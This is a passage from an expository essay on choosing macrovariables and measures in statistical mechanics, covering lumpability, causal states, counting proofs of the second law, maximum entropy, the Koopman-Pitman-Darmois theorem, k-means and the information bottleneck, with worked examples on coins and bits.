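where μ(x | A) is the probability of microstate x given that the system is in cell A. Strasberg and Esposito (2018), in *Non-Markovianity and negative entropy production rates*, point out that each choice of these inner probabilities defines a different process at the level of cells.

The probabilities of the states within a cell can also change while the system stays in that cell. Suppose states 1 and 2 are equally likely at the start, and the system stays in whichever one it starts in until it leaves the cell. The exit probability is 0.30 at the first step. If the system is still there afterwards, it is more likely to be in state 1, so the exit probability falls to 0.24 at the second step and 0.19 at the third. To predict the next cell, we need to know how long the system has been in this one.

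Some partitions fail the strong condition but satisfy a weaker one. *Lumpability Abstractions of Rule-based Systems* (2010) defines a process as weakly lumpable if its cells form a Markov chain for at least one starting distribution, and strongly lumpable if they do so for every starting distribution. Rosas and colleagues give an example with four states grouped into the cells A = {1, 2} and B = {3, 4}.

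| Present state | Present cell | Next state, with equal chances | Next cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 or 2 | A |
| 2 | A | 3 or 4 | B |
| 3 | B | 1 or 2 | A |
| 4 | B | 3 or 4 | B |

If all four states are equally likely at the start, the sequence of cells looks like fair coin tosses. But someone who knows the microstate can predict the next cell with certainty. If the system starts in A and is in state 1 with probability 0.9, the next cell is A with probability 0.9, and only later steps look like fair tosses. The law for the cells therefore depends on the measure.

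This dependence need not be circular, because the dynamics can supply the measure. In this chain, equal weights form the stationary distribution, which stays the same from step to step. Strasberg and Esposito discuss a theorem by Kemeny and Snell for chains that settle into a single stationary distribution. If a partition of such a chain is weakly lumpable for at least one starting distribution, it is weakly lumpable for the stationary one. So we can look for these partitions using the stationary distribution, which does not depend on a choice of macrovariable. The example also satisfies what *Weak lumping of left-invariant random walks on left cosets of finite groups* (2024) calls exact lumping. If the chain starts in its stationary distribution, even the full history of cells gives no information about which microstate in the present cell the system occupies.

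A real system may not start in its stationary distribution, however, and Rosas and colleagues note that such departures can disrupt a weakly lumpable description but not a strongly lumpable one. Strasberg and Esposito describe preparing suitable starting states by holding the system in one cell while its microstates settle. An experimenter does something similar by locking a piston and waiting for the gas behind it to come to rest. The resulting measure depends on which variable the experimenter held fixed, as in rule G, but this dependence is now a physical effect of the preparation.

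Strong lumpability needs no distribution over microstates, but it needs transition probabilities, and in deterministic mechanics each microstate has only one successor. The random steps in a Markov model represent surroundings that the model leaves out. Strasberg and Esposito treat removing a surrounding heat bath as itself a coarse-graining. They add that the usual Markov models assume the bath stays in local equilibrium, which is already an assumption about probabilities.

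Rosas and colleagues find that the energy of a model magnet follows a law of its own if all the spins are interchangeable. But the model's rule for flipping a spin already contains the energy change and the temperature of the surroundings, so the result is weak evidence that energy and temperature are natural variables. The coins give better evidence that the total number of heads is a natural variable, because the probability that a toss lands heads depends on the coin's shape and on how people toss it, and neither involves that total.

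### Several closed partitions of one system

According to *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024), merging the states of a Markov chain typically destroys the Markov property. Lumpability is therefore a strict condition, but several partitions of the same system can satisfy it. Two trivial partitions always do, one that puts all microstates in a single cell and one that gives each microstate its own cell.

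Two bits that flip independently have more such partitions. Suppose that at each step the first bit flips with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.2. Their exclusive-or is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match, so it changes when exactly one of them flips. That happens with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, whatever the present state.

| Variable | Cells | Probability of changing cell |
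|---|---|---|
| Constant | {00, 01, 10, 11} | 0 |
| First bit | {00, 01}, {10, 11} | 0.1 |
| Second bit | {00, 10}, {01, 11} | 0.2 |
| Exclusive-or | {00, 11}, {01, 10} | 0.26 |
| Both bits | {00}, {01}, {10}, {11} | 0.28 |

All five are strongly lumpable, and the other ten partitions of the four states are not. For example, recording only whether both bits are 1 fails. The system enters 11 with probability 0.08 from 01, 0.18 from 10 and 0.02 from 00, so knowing that the bits are not both 1 does not determine the probability that they will both be 1 next. If the two bits flipped with the same probability, the partition by number of ones would also be strongly lumpable.

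We could exclude the exclusive-or by requiring that the variables describe independent parts of the system. The two bits flip independently of each other, but the exclusive-or changes in 80% of the steps in which the first bit flips and in only 20% of the others. This requirement is a preference about descriptions, and lumpability doesn't imply it.

The four coins have the same problem. If the tosses are fair, the first coin changes face with probability 1/8 at each step, whatever the other coins show, so it also follows a law of its own. The dynamics pick out the number of heads from millions of partitions with the same cell sizes, but they give no reason to prefer it to the first coin's face, which divides the sixteen states into two cells of eight.

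Rosas and colleagues show that the partitions that predict themselves form a lattice, an ordering from fine to coarse in which any two members have a closest common refinement and a closest common coarsening. In one of their examples, a walker moves at random through a network of tightly connected communities. The walker's future communities can be predicted from its past ones, and knowing the exact node would not improve the prediction. If some communities have 10 members and others have 20, the size of the walker's community can be predicted from past sizes in the same way, because communities of the same size behave alike. The node, the community and the community size are three nested levels of description, and all three are correct.

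They also propose simplifying the lattice by treating partitions as equivalent if they lead to the same predictive model. Suppose the second of our two bits flipped with probability 0.5. It would pass the test for lumpability, but its present value would give no information about its next one, so Rosas and colleagues would count it as equivalent to the constant. This removes descriptions that pass the test only because they predict nothing, but it leaves the nested levels of the network in place.

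### Refining what an observer can see

Shalizi and Moore use the observer to choose among the partitions that the dynamics allow. They start with the variables the observer can measure, whose present values may not predict their later values well. The observer then adds variables until the present values suffice to predict the later ones. Shalizi and Moore argue that any initial set of observables has a unique coarsest description that predicts them as well as possible, and they identify macrostates with the states of that description.

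One of their examples is a particle that moves at a constant velocity. Its present position isn't enough to predict the next, because we don't know how fast it is going. Two successive positions are enough, and so are the position and velocity together. Another example is a magnet whose response to a magnetic field depends on the fields applied to it earlier. To predict the response, we can keep a record of those fields or measure the magnetisation instead.

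The procedure can also remove distinctions. Nematic liquid crystals contain rod-shaped molecules, and the average direction of the rods is an important variable. Because each rod looks the same from either end, an instrument that distinguishes a direction from its opposite would return one or the other at random, so merging the two loses nothing. The result also depends on the time between measurements. If we measure the pressure and energy of a litre of gas once a year, with its temperature and number of molecules fixed, one measurement doesn't help us predict the next, and the best description has a single cell.

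Shalizi and Moore make this precise with causal states. Two histories of observations h and h′ belong to the same causal state if

Pr(future | h) = Pr(future | h′)

for every possible future. Merging two histories that give different probabilities would lose predictive information, and separating two that give the same probabilities would gain none. This is why the causal states are the coarsest description that keeps everything the past reveals about the future. The sequence of causal states is also a Markov process, even when the sequence of observations isn't.

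The resulting description depends on which variable the observer starts with. Shalizi and Moore accept this dependence and conclude that "Nature has no preferred questions." For the two flipping bits, an observer who starts with the first bit can predict it without the second, and an observer who starts with the exclusive-or also needs no other variable to predict it. If an observer can see only whether both bits are 1, the coarsest strongly lumpable refinement separates all four microstates.

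They do suggest comparing levels of description by the fraction of the information in a variable that helps to predict its future. They consider a cubic centimetre of argon in which only the internal energy fluctuates. Specifying the energy takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 help to predict it a millisecond later, a fraction of 0.87. For the full microstate, they estimate 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits and a fraction of 0.5, even over a nanosecond. On their definition, a coarse description emerges from a finer one if its fraction is higher.

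For our two bits, this measure gives 0.53 for the first bit, 0.28 for the second, 0.17 for the exclusive-or and 0.40 for both bits together. Only the first bit emerges from the full description, so the criterion singles out one partition, which lumpability did not. The calculation uses the stationary distribution, in which all four states are equally likely, and the dynamics determine that distribution without any partition. But the criterion favours variables that change slowly and predictably, which may not be the ones an observer wants to know about.

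Shalizi and Moore also note that their account doesn't explain why so many good macrovariables are extensive, like volume or energy, or why temperature is useful for systems that have very little in common microscopically.

### The ensemble behind the causal states

The definition of a causal state contains conditional probabilities, which in a deterministic system have to come from uncertainty about the microstate. Shalizi and Moore represent this uncertainty with an ensemble, a collection of copies of the system in various microstates. The definition requires some ensemble, but they don't assume that it is one of the standard distributions of statistical mechanics, or even that it is stationary.

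The endless string of binary digits, read one leading digit at a time, shows that the choice of ensemble can change the causal states. If the digits are independent fair coin tosses, no history helps to predict the next reading, so there is one causal state. If instead each digit repeats the one before it with probability 0.9, the last reading helps to predict the next, so there are two. The dynamics and the instrument are the same in both cases, and both ensembles are stationary. The example contradicts Shalizi and Moore's statement that the microscopic dynamics fix the causal states entirely once we have chosen the observables.

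The ensemble doesn't matter if the observed partition is strongly lumpable. Every microstate in a cell then gives the same probabilities for the next cell, so any mixture of them does too. The causal states are the cells, or groups of cells with the same probabilities for future observations. When the observer's readings leave out something relevant to the future, the causal states depend on how likely the hidden alternatives are.

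When the microscopic dynamics are random, causal states may not correspond to a partition of the microstates. Rosas and colleagues describe a chain with three states, a, b and c, and an observer who can see only whether the system is in a. Suppose a and b both lead to a, b and c with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, while c leads to a with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays at c. One step after the system leaves a, it is equally likely to be in b or c, so the probability of returning to a is 0.25. After a second step away, c is more likely than b and the probability falls to 0.16. After a third, it falls to 0.12. Each additional step away gives a different prediction, so three microstates produce infinitely many causal states. These represent degrees of belief about whether the system is in b or c.

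This need not make the derivation circular. Shalizi and Moore point to algorithms that recover causal states from measured data, given enough data and some mild statistical assumptions. The probabilities then come from observed frequencies, and the derivation starts with the instrument and the preparation of the systems and ends with the macrostates. The results hold for systems prepared in the same way. But if a physicist builds the ensemble by spreading probability uniformly over macrostates, they are using rule G again, and the causal states may reflect the macrostates they started with.

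Shalizi and Moore admit that they haven't explained why we may treat a mechanical system statistically at all. They reject maximum entropy as a general justification. The mathematician Shun-ichi Amari showed that maximum-entropy distributions are those with the least statistical dependence between variables, but Shalizi and Moore reply that if real systems evolve towards such distributions, this is a contingent fact about their dynamics. They hope instead for an explanation from ergodic theory, together with the assumption that the initial conditions of the world were "generic". Saying which initial conditions are generic normally requires a measure, or at least a rule for deciding which sets are negligible.

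### A counting proof of the second law

Wentworth and Lorell have given a proof of the second law that uses no ensemble. It makes three assumptions:

- The microstate evolves reversibly, so two different microstates never turn into the same one.
- The macrostate is a function of the microstate.
- The present macrostate determines the next macrostate.

Suppose the present macrostate contains W microstates. They all move into the same next macrostate, by the third assumption, and they remain distinct, by the first. So the next macrostate contains at least W microstates, and Boltzmann's entropy can't fall. If other macrostates also move into it, it has to be larger still. The proof doesn't use equilibrium, energy or the probability of any microstate.

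Goldstein and colleagues' ideal case rests on the same reasoning but uses phase-space volume instead of a count. In *H-Theorems from Autonomous Equations*, De Roeck, Maes and Netočný trace the first clear statement of this reasoning to Jaynes's 1965 paper.

The argument depends mostly on the third assumption. For a deterministic system, this assumption is equivalent to strong lumpability, since every microstate in a cell must move to the same next cell. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that many real processes violate it. Roulette wheels and Geiger counters, for example, turn microscopic differences into different macroscopic outcomes.

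The assumption also requires the right choice of variables. De Roeck and colleagues discuss a quantity that behaves like the position of a pendulum whose swings gradually die away. If we know where the pendulum was released, we can predict its whole motion. But if its present position is the only macrovariable, we can't tell which way it is moving, and an entropy that depends only on position will rise and fall as it swings. Adding the velocity fixes this problem, as it did for Shalizi and Moore's particle. So the second law can fail for one set of macrovariables and hold for another in the same system, and the dynamics determine the sets for which it holds.

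When the assumption holds, we can compare the sizes of macrostates without examining microstates. Wentworth and Lorell describe an insulated piston that bounces on a cushion of air, with negligible friction, and keeps returning to the same macrostate. The number of microstates can't fall during the cycle and must return to its starting value, so all the macrostates in the cycle are equally large. An experimenter can also connect several identical pistons to find the ratios between the entropies of different cycles. This gives the size of each macrostate up to a constant that amounts to a choice of units, but it doesn't determine how to divide a macrostate into smaller sets.

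But the exact version of the assumption is too strong for a second law in which entropy rises. De Roeck and colleagues prove that if a fixed partition of a finite reversible system satisfies it for every macrostate, the entropy stays constant. Each macrostate the system enters must be at least as large as the one it left. The total size is finite, so the system must eventually return to a macrostate it has already visited, and all the macrostates in that loop must be equally large. No macrostate outside the loop can lead into it, because each macrostate in the loop is already filled by microstates from the one before.

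Irreversible behaviour therefore requires some exceptions to the macroscopic law. Let r be the fraction of microstates in the present macrostate that move to the expected next one. If the dynamics preserve the measure, the next macrostate is at least r times as large as the present one, so

S(next) ≥ S(present) + k ln r.

If r is one half, the entropy can fall by at most 0.7k. If only one microstate in a million follows the law, it can fall by at most 14k, which is still undetectable in a gas. For a roulette wheel with 37 equally likely outcomes, the entropy can fall by at most 3.6k per spin.

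De Roeck and colleagues prove a version of this for systems with very many particles. The fraction r may shrink as the number of particles N grows, but if (ln r)/N approaches zero, the entropy per particle can't decrease in the limit. They don't need the common assumption that the microstates arriving in a macrostate are spread through it as if at random. *What is nonequilibrium?* (2026) presents the same connection between a self-contained macroscopic law and rising entropy.

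An exact macroscopic law holds for every microstate, so anyone can check it without choosing a measure. An approximate law allows exceptions, and the fraction of microstates for which it holds depends on the measure. De Roeck and colleagues use a measure that the dynamics preserve, so they don't derive it from the macrovariables. As with typicality, moderate differences between such measures are harmless. Two of them agree on whether a partition passes the test if the logarithm of the factor between them grows more slowly than N. But under a measure concentrated on microstates from which a gas gathers in a corner, those exceptions would become typical, and a different macroscopic law would pass.

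## Self-consistent pairs of macrovariables and measures

Requiring a macroscopic law rules out most partitions, but several often remain, and an approximate law still depends on a measure. Another approach is to keep both F and G and look for self-consistent pairs of macrovariables and measures, using rules strict enough to exclude some macrovariables.

### The maximum-entropy loop

The most familiar version of rule G is the maximum-entropy recipe. It takes a list of statistics T(x) = (T₁(x), …, T_k(x)), which are macrovariables with numerical values, and a required average t_j for each. Millidge (2021), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, derives the resulting distribution with Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for maximising a quantity under constraints. For a finite set of microstates, the quantity to maximise is

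−Σ p(x) ln p(x) + θ·(Σ p(x) T(x) − t) − λ(Σ p(x) − 1)

The first term is the entropy. The multipliers θ, one for each statistic, enforce the averages, and λ keeps the total probability at 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each p(x) to zero gives

−ln p(x) − 1 + θ·T(x) − λ = 0

and therefore

p(x) = exp(θ·T(x)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·T(x)).

For four coins that show 3.6 heads on average, T is the number of heads and θ is ln 9. A state with h heads has probability 9ʰ/10,000, so HHHH has probability 0.6561, as before.

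A statistic is sufficient for θ if, once we know its value, the other details of the data tell us nothing more about θ. T passes this test. If N(t) microstates share the value T = t, each has probability exp(θ·t)/Z(θ), so

p(x | T = t) = exp(θ·t) / (N(t) exp(θ·t)) = 1/N(t).

The parameter θ cancels. If we know that three of the four coins show heads, each of the four possible arrangements has probability 1/4, whether each coin lands heads 90% of the time or 20%.

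Now let F return the smallest sufficient statistic for the family of distributions that G produces as θ varies. The ratio of a microstate's probabilities under two values of θ determines one combination of the components of T, and enough such ratios determine all of them. F therefore returns T without any redundant components. This holds for every T, not just for the number of heads and the first coin in the coin example.

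An absurd statistic can be just as self-consistent as a sensible one. Let T be 1 if the coins show HTTH and 0 otherwise. G gives HTTH a weight of e^θ and every other state a weight of 1, and F then returns T as the only thing worth knowing. T is sufficient under this measure, but that gives no reason to care about HTTH.

For continuous variables, the recipe also needs a starting measure, which G reweights and which going round the loop never tests. The recipe needs this measure because "most spread out" means as close as possible to some distribution that counts as evenly spread. MIT lecture notes write an exponential family, the general name for distributions of this form, with an extra factor h(x) that doesn't depend on θ, and then absorb h into the underlying measure. Choosing h amounts to choosing what counts as even. Boltzmann's equal steps of energy and his equal cells of momentum correspond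 to different choices, and they gave different distributions for the same average energy.

Millidge's theory does include a test. He answers a set of queries using both the maximum-entropy distribution and the system's actual distribution, and defines the "leakiness" of an abstraction as the divergence between the two sets of answers. Suppose the coins are independent and each lands heads with probability 0.9, and the query is for the complete microstate. Knowing the average number of heads gives the actual distribution, so the leakiness is zero. If only the average for the first coin is known, the other three coins are fair under the maximum-entropy distribution, and the leakiness is 1.59 bits.

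This test excludes variables because the actual distribution comes from outside the loop. But if the query is only about the first coin, both abstractions have zero leakiness. Millidge accepts that an abstraction is good only relative to a set of queries, but he also gives an intuitive argument that many systems have summaries that serve a wide range of queries. He expects this because random interactions preserve some information and destroy the rest, which drives many systems towards a few standard distributions.

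### When a short summary exists

In the mid-1930s, Bernard Koopman, Edwin Pitman and Georges Darmois independently found a connection between exponential families and compact summaries. Their theorem concerns repeated measurements x₁, …, xₙ under three conditions:

- The measurements are independent and have the same distribution p(x|θ).
- The set of possible values does not depend on θ.
- The densities and the summary satisfy certain smoothness conditions.

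If a sufficient statistic exists whose number of components stays fixed as n grows, then the distribution must have the form

p(x|θ) = h(x) exp(f(θ)·g(x)) / Z(θ)

and the sum of g(xᵢ) over all the measurements is sufficient. For a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, g(x) is the pair (x, x²). Two totals, together with the number of measurements, then summarise any amount of data.

The proof depends on independence. The logarithm of the ratio between the data's probability under each θ and under a reference value θ₀ contains all the information in the data about θ. For independent measurements, this logarithm is a sum with one term per measurement, and each term is a function of θ. A fixed number of components must determine the sum, however many measurements we add. Under the smoothness conditions, this is possible only if every term is a combination of the same few functions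 of θ, which gives the exponential form.

Each condition matters. If x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and an unknown θ, the theorem doesn't apply because the range of x depends on θ. The largest measurement is then a sufficient summary, although the family isn't exponential. A reader of Wentworth's work on the theorem pointed out that one real number can encode any list of real numbers. For example, interleaving the digits of 0.123 and 0.456 gives 0.142536. Without smoothness conditions, requiring a fixed number of components would therefore exclude nothing.

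Wentworth, in *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, drops the requirement that the measurements be independent. He assumes a sparse causal model, in which each variable interacts directly with only a few others, and a summary with D components. Nearly all the variables must then follow an exponential form. If no variable has more than k others in its Markov blanket, there are fewer than k²D exceptions. He gives the example of a circuit built from simple logic gates, for which k is 6. A six-number summary of a million-gate circuit would allow fewer than 216 exceptions.

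Wentworth concludes that most abstractions should have approximately exponential distributions. One reader objected that the exceptions can take any form, so the theorem no longer determines what the whole sufficient statistic looks like. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth also pointed out that maximum-entropy distributions usually arise from constraints on averages, and that the theorem links these constraints to compact summaries but doesn't explain why such constraints should occur in nature.

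*Maxent and Abstractions* offers two partial arguments for the same conclusion and acknowledges that neither is fully satisfying. Its formula for the distribution of the low-level variables given the high-level ones multiplies an existing low-level distribution by an exponential factor. Here too, the macrovariables alone don't determine the measure.

The maximum-entropy loop remains because any choice of g produces an exponential family with a compact summary. The theorem therefore restricts the form of the measure without favouring one macrovariable over another. If experiments show that a family is exponential, we can read off its summary, but we can't infer that it is exponential just because G always produces exponential families.

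The exponential form may also be less necessary than it seems. Cook (2020) reports in *Sufficient statistic paradox* that the statistician Persi Diaconis saw a paradox in the theorem, since modern statistics uses far richer families of distributions. Gayen and Kumar (2022), in *Generalized Fisher-Darmois-Koopman-Pitman Theorem and Rao-Blackwell Type Estimators for Power-Law Distributions*, replace the usual likelihood function with alternatives that statisticians use to limit the influence of outliers. With these alternatives, certain power-law families also have a fixed number of sufficient statistics.

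*KPD is a weak obstruction* proposes replacing independence with the requirement that inferences not depend on the order of the data. It also replaces entropy with other measures of spread. In one example, an experimenter has measured the overall proportions of two isotopes in a sheet of carbon. Different measures of spread all reproduce those proportions but give different distributions of the isotopes among the hexagons of the lattice.

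The same thing happens with four coins that show 2.5 heads on average. Maximising entropy makes each coin land heads with probability 0.625, so TTTT has probability 0.02. If we instead minimise the sum of the squared probabilities, which also favours even distributions, a state with h heads has probability h/32, so TTTT has probability 0. In both cases, a microstate's probability depends only on its number of heads. The macrovariable returns to itself under either version of G, although the two measures differ.

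### Four coins in a ring

The loop can narrow the choice of macrovariables only if it includes a condition that T does not automatically satisfy. Suppose the four coins sit in a ring, and at each step every coin moves one place round without turning over. HHHT becomes THHH, then HTHH, then HHTH. A distribution that stays the same over time must give these four states equal probability. This requirement comes from the dynamics and does not depend on any macrovariable.

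The first coin fails the self-consistency test. If G makes the first coin land heads with probability 0.9 and the others fair, HHHT has probability 0.1125 and THHH has probability 0.0125. After one step, the biased coin is in second place. The number of heads passes the test because rotating the coins doesn't change it.

But a finer variable also passes. The shift sorts the 16 microstates into six classes, and no state ever leaves its class.

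| Class | Microstates | Heads | Unlike neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHHH | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| HHHT | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| HHTT | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| HTHT | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| HTTT | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| TTTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The six-class label splits the two-heads cell into four states in which the heads are next to each other and two in which heads and tails alternate. This lowers the entropy of HTHT from k ln 6, or 1.79k, when we record only the number of heads, to k ln 2, or 0.69k, when we record the class.

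For a given partition, let G fix the probability of each cell and spread it evenly over the cell's microstates. The resulting measure is invariant for every choice of cell probabilities only if each cell consists of whole classes. Of the roughly 10.5 billion partitions of the 16 microstates, 203 meet this condition. They include the partitions by number of heads and by number of unlike neighbours, but also the partition that records only whether heads and tails alternate, which few people would consider a natural variable.

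A tie-breaking rule could pick one of the 203. Taking the finest partition that passes gives the six-class label, which is equivalent to recording both the number of heads and the number of unlike neighbours. If we required invariance under every rearrangement of the coins, not only rotation, the same rule would give the number of heads. Which label the rule gives therefore depends on whether it matters physically which coins are neighbours. It does if the coins are small magnets, but probably not if they are ordinary coins tossed separately.

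The condition also leaves the probabilities of the classes open, with five free values, because it fixes only the relative probabilities of states within a class. Any system whose dynamics are not ergodic has the same freedom.

### Two equations for two unknowns

Wentworth answers the charge of circularity by comparing definitions to equations in *When Are Circular Definitions A Problem?*. He expects isolated solutions whenever there are as many equations as unknowns and no equation repeats another. He considers a small set of solutions harmless, but a continuum a problem.

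Clustering is his main example, because he thinks of many words as names for clusters of similar things. We recognise dogs by their general properties, and we learn those properties from the animals we count as dogs. In a clustering algorithm, the assignment of points to clusters acts as the macrovariable, and the parameters of the clusters describe a simple measure. Each depends on the other, but both also depend on the data, so the two equations are not copies of each other.

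The standard k-means algorithm illustrates this. It assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. Suppose we use it to divide the points (0,0), (0,1), (3,0) and (3,1) into two clusters.

If we group the points into left and right, the centres are (0, 0.5) and (3, 0.5). Every point is closest to its own centre, so this grouping is a fixed point. If we group them into top and bottom, the centres are (1.5, 1) and (1.5, 0). Each point's squared distance is 2.25 to its own centre and 3.25 to the other, so this grouping is also a fixed point. The sum of squared distances from points to their own centres is 1 for left and right and 9 for top and bottom.

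Four points can be divided into two non-empty groups in seven ways. The four that separate one point from the other three all fail. If (0,0) is alone, for instance, (0,1) is closer to it than to the average of its own group, so it switches groups. Pairing the points diagonally puts both centres in the same place, so every point is equally close to both, and the slightest shift in one centre breaks the tie. Wentworth is right that the circularity isn't vicious, because it eliminates most candidates and leaves two stable ones.

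The grouping the algorithm finds depends on where it starts. If we use two of the data points as the initial centres, four of the six possible pairs lead to the left and right grouping, and two lead to top and bottom. We could prefer left and right because its squared error is smaller, but this adds a third rule, whose result depends on the units. If we multiply every vertical coordinate by 4, both groupings remain fixed points, but the error for left and right rises to 16, while the error for top and bottom stays at 9.

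The choice of axes matters even more. If we record only the horizontal coordinate, the only stable division is into left and right, and if we record only the vertical one, the only stable division is into top and bottom. For this reason, one critic objected that clustering doesn't remove the circularity in the case of dogs. To know that we should compare fur, barks and genomes, we already need some idea of what dogs are like, so the circularity moves from the choice of objects to the choice of properties.

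Wentworth answered that the dog cluster hardly depends on the choice of axes. We find roughly the same animals whether we recognise dogs by their genomes or by their faces, fur and barks. He recommended using a wide variety of axes and looking for the clusters that remain when the axes change. But he conceded that the choice of axes is a separate freedom, which the point about equations does not remove. The critic found the stability interesting but noted that it holds among axes we already consider relevant.

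We can test this answer by giving the four points more properties. Suppose there are eleven axes, each with the same gap between its two values. Ten separate left from right, and one separates top from bottom. Any three axes we choose include at least two that separate left from right, so grouping the points into left and right always gives the smaller error. This result is as robust as Wentworth hoped. But someone whose list contained ten top-and-bottom axes and one left-and-right axis would find the opposite grouping equally robust.

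Robustness therefore depends on how many axes of each kind are on the list, which amounts to a measure over properties. Biology may supply a good measure for dogs, because ancestry causes thousands of traits to vary together, including traits that nobody had considered when they first used the word "dog". This shared variation is evidence about dogs that the fixed point alone would not have provided.

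Philosophers have had a similar argument about natural kinds, which are categories that exist in nature however people classify things. HLRS's *Does clustering identify natural kinds?* describes one such dispute. David Watson claimed that some clustering algorithms can identify some natural kinds, and Tom Sterkenburg replied that no general guarantee supports this claim. Watson then explained that he had meant only that any attempt to identify natural kinds needs something like clustering. The four points are compatible with this weaker claim, since clustering reduced seven candidates to two.

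### What fixed-point theorems guarantee

Substituting M = F(μ) into μ = G(M) gives a single map, μ → G(F(μ)). If this map leaves a measure μ unchanged, then μ and the macrovariable F(μ) form a self-consistent pair. General fixed-point theorems give conditions under which maps like this one have such a measure.

By Brouwer's theorem, any continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex region of finite-dimensional space into itself has at least one fixed point. In one dimension, a continuous function f that sends the interval from 0 to 1 into itself has f(0) at or above 0 and f(1) at or below 1, so its graph must meet the line y = x, and f has a fixed point where they meet. The probability distributions over 16 microstates form a 15-dimensional region that satisfies the theorem's conditions.

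Two things limit what this guarantees for macrovariables. The first is that Brouwer's theorem requires a continuous map, but a rule that returns a partition often jumps, so a fixed point may or may not exist. For example, when four coins go from exactly fair to very slightly biased, the coarsest variable that determines a state's probability changes from a constant to the number of heads.

The second is that a fixed point may be trivial. If M is a constant, it imposes no constraint, and maximum entropy makes all 16 states equally likely. The coarsest variable that determines their probabilities is then the constant, so the constant and the uniform measure are a self-consistent pair. If a theorem guarantees at least one solution, this may be the only one. At the other extreme, the identity map also satisfies Brouwer's conditions, and every measure is a fixed point of it.

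The contraction theorem, due to Stefan Banach, gives a stronger result under a stronger condition. Suppose that applying the map Φ always brings two points closer by at least a fixed factor:

d(Φ(a), Φ(b)) ≤ c d(a, b), with c less than 1.

Here d is a distance, and the space must be complete, meaning roughly that it has no missing points. Φ then has exactly one fixed point, and applying Φ repeatedly from any starting point converges to it.

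Wentworth's equations x = y − 1 and y = x/2 meet this condition. Substituting one into the other gives the map x → x/2 − 1, which halves distances. Applied repeatedly from 6, it gives 2, 0, −1, −1.5 and −1.75, and approaches −2. The redundant pair x = y − 1 and y = x + 1 gives the map x → x, which leaves distances unchanged. K-means on the four points can't be a contraction, because it has more than one fixed point.

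Physicists often use self-consistent equations, usually to find the value of a macrovariable they have already chosen. In a simple model of a magnet, the chosen macrovariable is the average alignment m of the spins. Each spin responds to the average alignment of all the others, which leads to m = tanh(Km), where K is the strength of the interaction relative to the temperature. If K is 0.5, the right-hand side is a contraction, so the only solution is m = 0. If K is 2, there are three solutions, m = 0 and m ≈ ±0.96.

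If there are finitely many candidate partitions, we don't need such a theorem. For the coins in a ring, we could apply both rules to each of the 203 partitions and see which ones are mapped back to themselves. The useful result is the number that are not, which neither theorem gives unless the map is a contraction.

### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999, is the best-known method that derives a summary from self-consistent equations. It starts with two variables, X and Y, and looks for a compressed version M of X that retains information about Y. For example, X could be a gas's microstate now and Y its pressure a minute later. The method chooses M to minimise

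I(X;M) − β I(M;Y)

where β sets how much compression we are willing to give up for each bit of information about Y. M can be a soft partition, in which each x has a probability of belonging to each cell, much like the fuzzy macrostates of Goldstein and colleagues.

*The information bottleneck method* shows that the best M satisfies an equation whose right-hand side depends on M itself. *The Dual Information Bottleneck* (2020) writes out the full set of three equations:

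p(m|x) = p(m) exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|m)]) / Z(x, β)

p(m) = Σ p(m|x) p(x), summed over x

p(y|m) = Σ p(y|x) p(x|m), summed over x

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The first equation says that x tends to belong to cells whose predictions about Y are similar to those x itself gives. The other two give each cell's size and predictions, which depend on the values of x that belong to it. One solves the equations by starting with a guess and applying them in turn. *The Dual Information Bottleneck* notes that this converges to a stationary point, where small changes to M improve the solution only negligibly, if at all.

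*The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation* (2023) points out that the equations also have sub-optimal solutions, so a stationary point need not be the best one. For example, suppose M is independent of X. Every cell then has the same conditional distribution over Y, so the first equation gives every x the same probabilities of being assigned to each cell. M therefore remains independent of X, whatever the value of β.

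Suppose Y is a fair coin toss and X copies it with a 10% chance of error. If β is below about 1.56, the best M is a constant, because compression lowers the quantity to minimise by more than the lost information about Y raises it. If β is 2, a better solution has two cells, and M agrees with X about 95% of the time. M then has 0.70 bits of information about X and 0.41 about Y, so the quantity is −0.12. The constant still satisfies the equations at β = 2, but gives a value of 0.

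This resembles the loop between F and G, except that one measure stays fixed. *Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2013) describes the joint distribution of the two original variables as "assumed given", and no step of the calculation changes it. The distributions p(m) and p(y|m) change, but they follow from the joint distribution and the current choice of M. The method is therefore a version of rule F that has to be computed iteratively. It is circular in the sense that critics of coarse-graining object to only if someone used the summary to obtain the joint distribution. Natural latents likewise take a shared distribution as given.

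The summary M also depends on Y. If X is the state of four coins and Y is the first coin's face, M retains information about the first coin. If Y is the bias of the mint that made all four, M retains information about the number of heads. The person using the method chooses Y, much as Wentworth's early definition of abstraction relied on a list of queries.

### Choosing statistics by the entropy they leave

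*Minimax entropy* (2025) comes closer to updating both the variables and the measure. It keeps maximum entropy as rule G but adds a rule for choosing the statistics. Each candidate set of averages, matched to the data, gives a maximum-entropy model, and we should prefer the set whose model has the least entropy. Machine-learning researchers first proposed this principle, and scientists have recently applied it to complex living systems.

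Data compression justifies choosing the statistics whose maximum-entropy model has the lowest entropy, because that model gives the shortest average code for the data. Encoding the data with a model q takes an average code length of −Σ p_data(x) log q(x). For a maximum-entropy model, log q(x) is a constant plus a linear combination of the chosen statistics, and those statistics have the same averages under the model as in the data. Replacing p_data with q therefore leaves the sum unchanged, so the average code length equals the model's entropy.

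In the ring of coins, this can decide between variables that symmetry could not separate. In one data set, the coins are independent and land heads with probability 0.9. In a second, neighbours tend to match because each unlike pair of neighbours halves a state's probability. The table gives the entropy, in bits, of the maximum-entropy model that matches the data on one average.

| Data | Number of heads | First coin | Unlike neighbours |
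|---|---|---|---|
| Independent coins, 0.9 heads | 1.88 | 3.47 | 2.88 |
| Neighbours tend to match | 4 | 4 | 3.63 |

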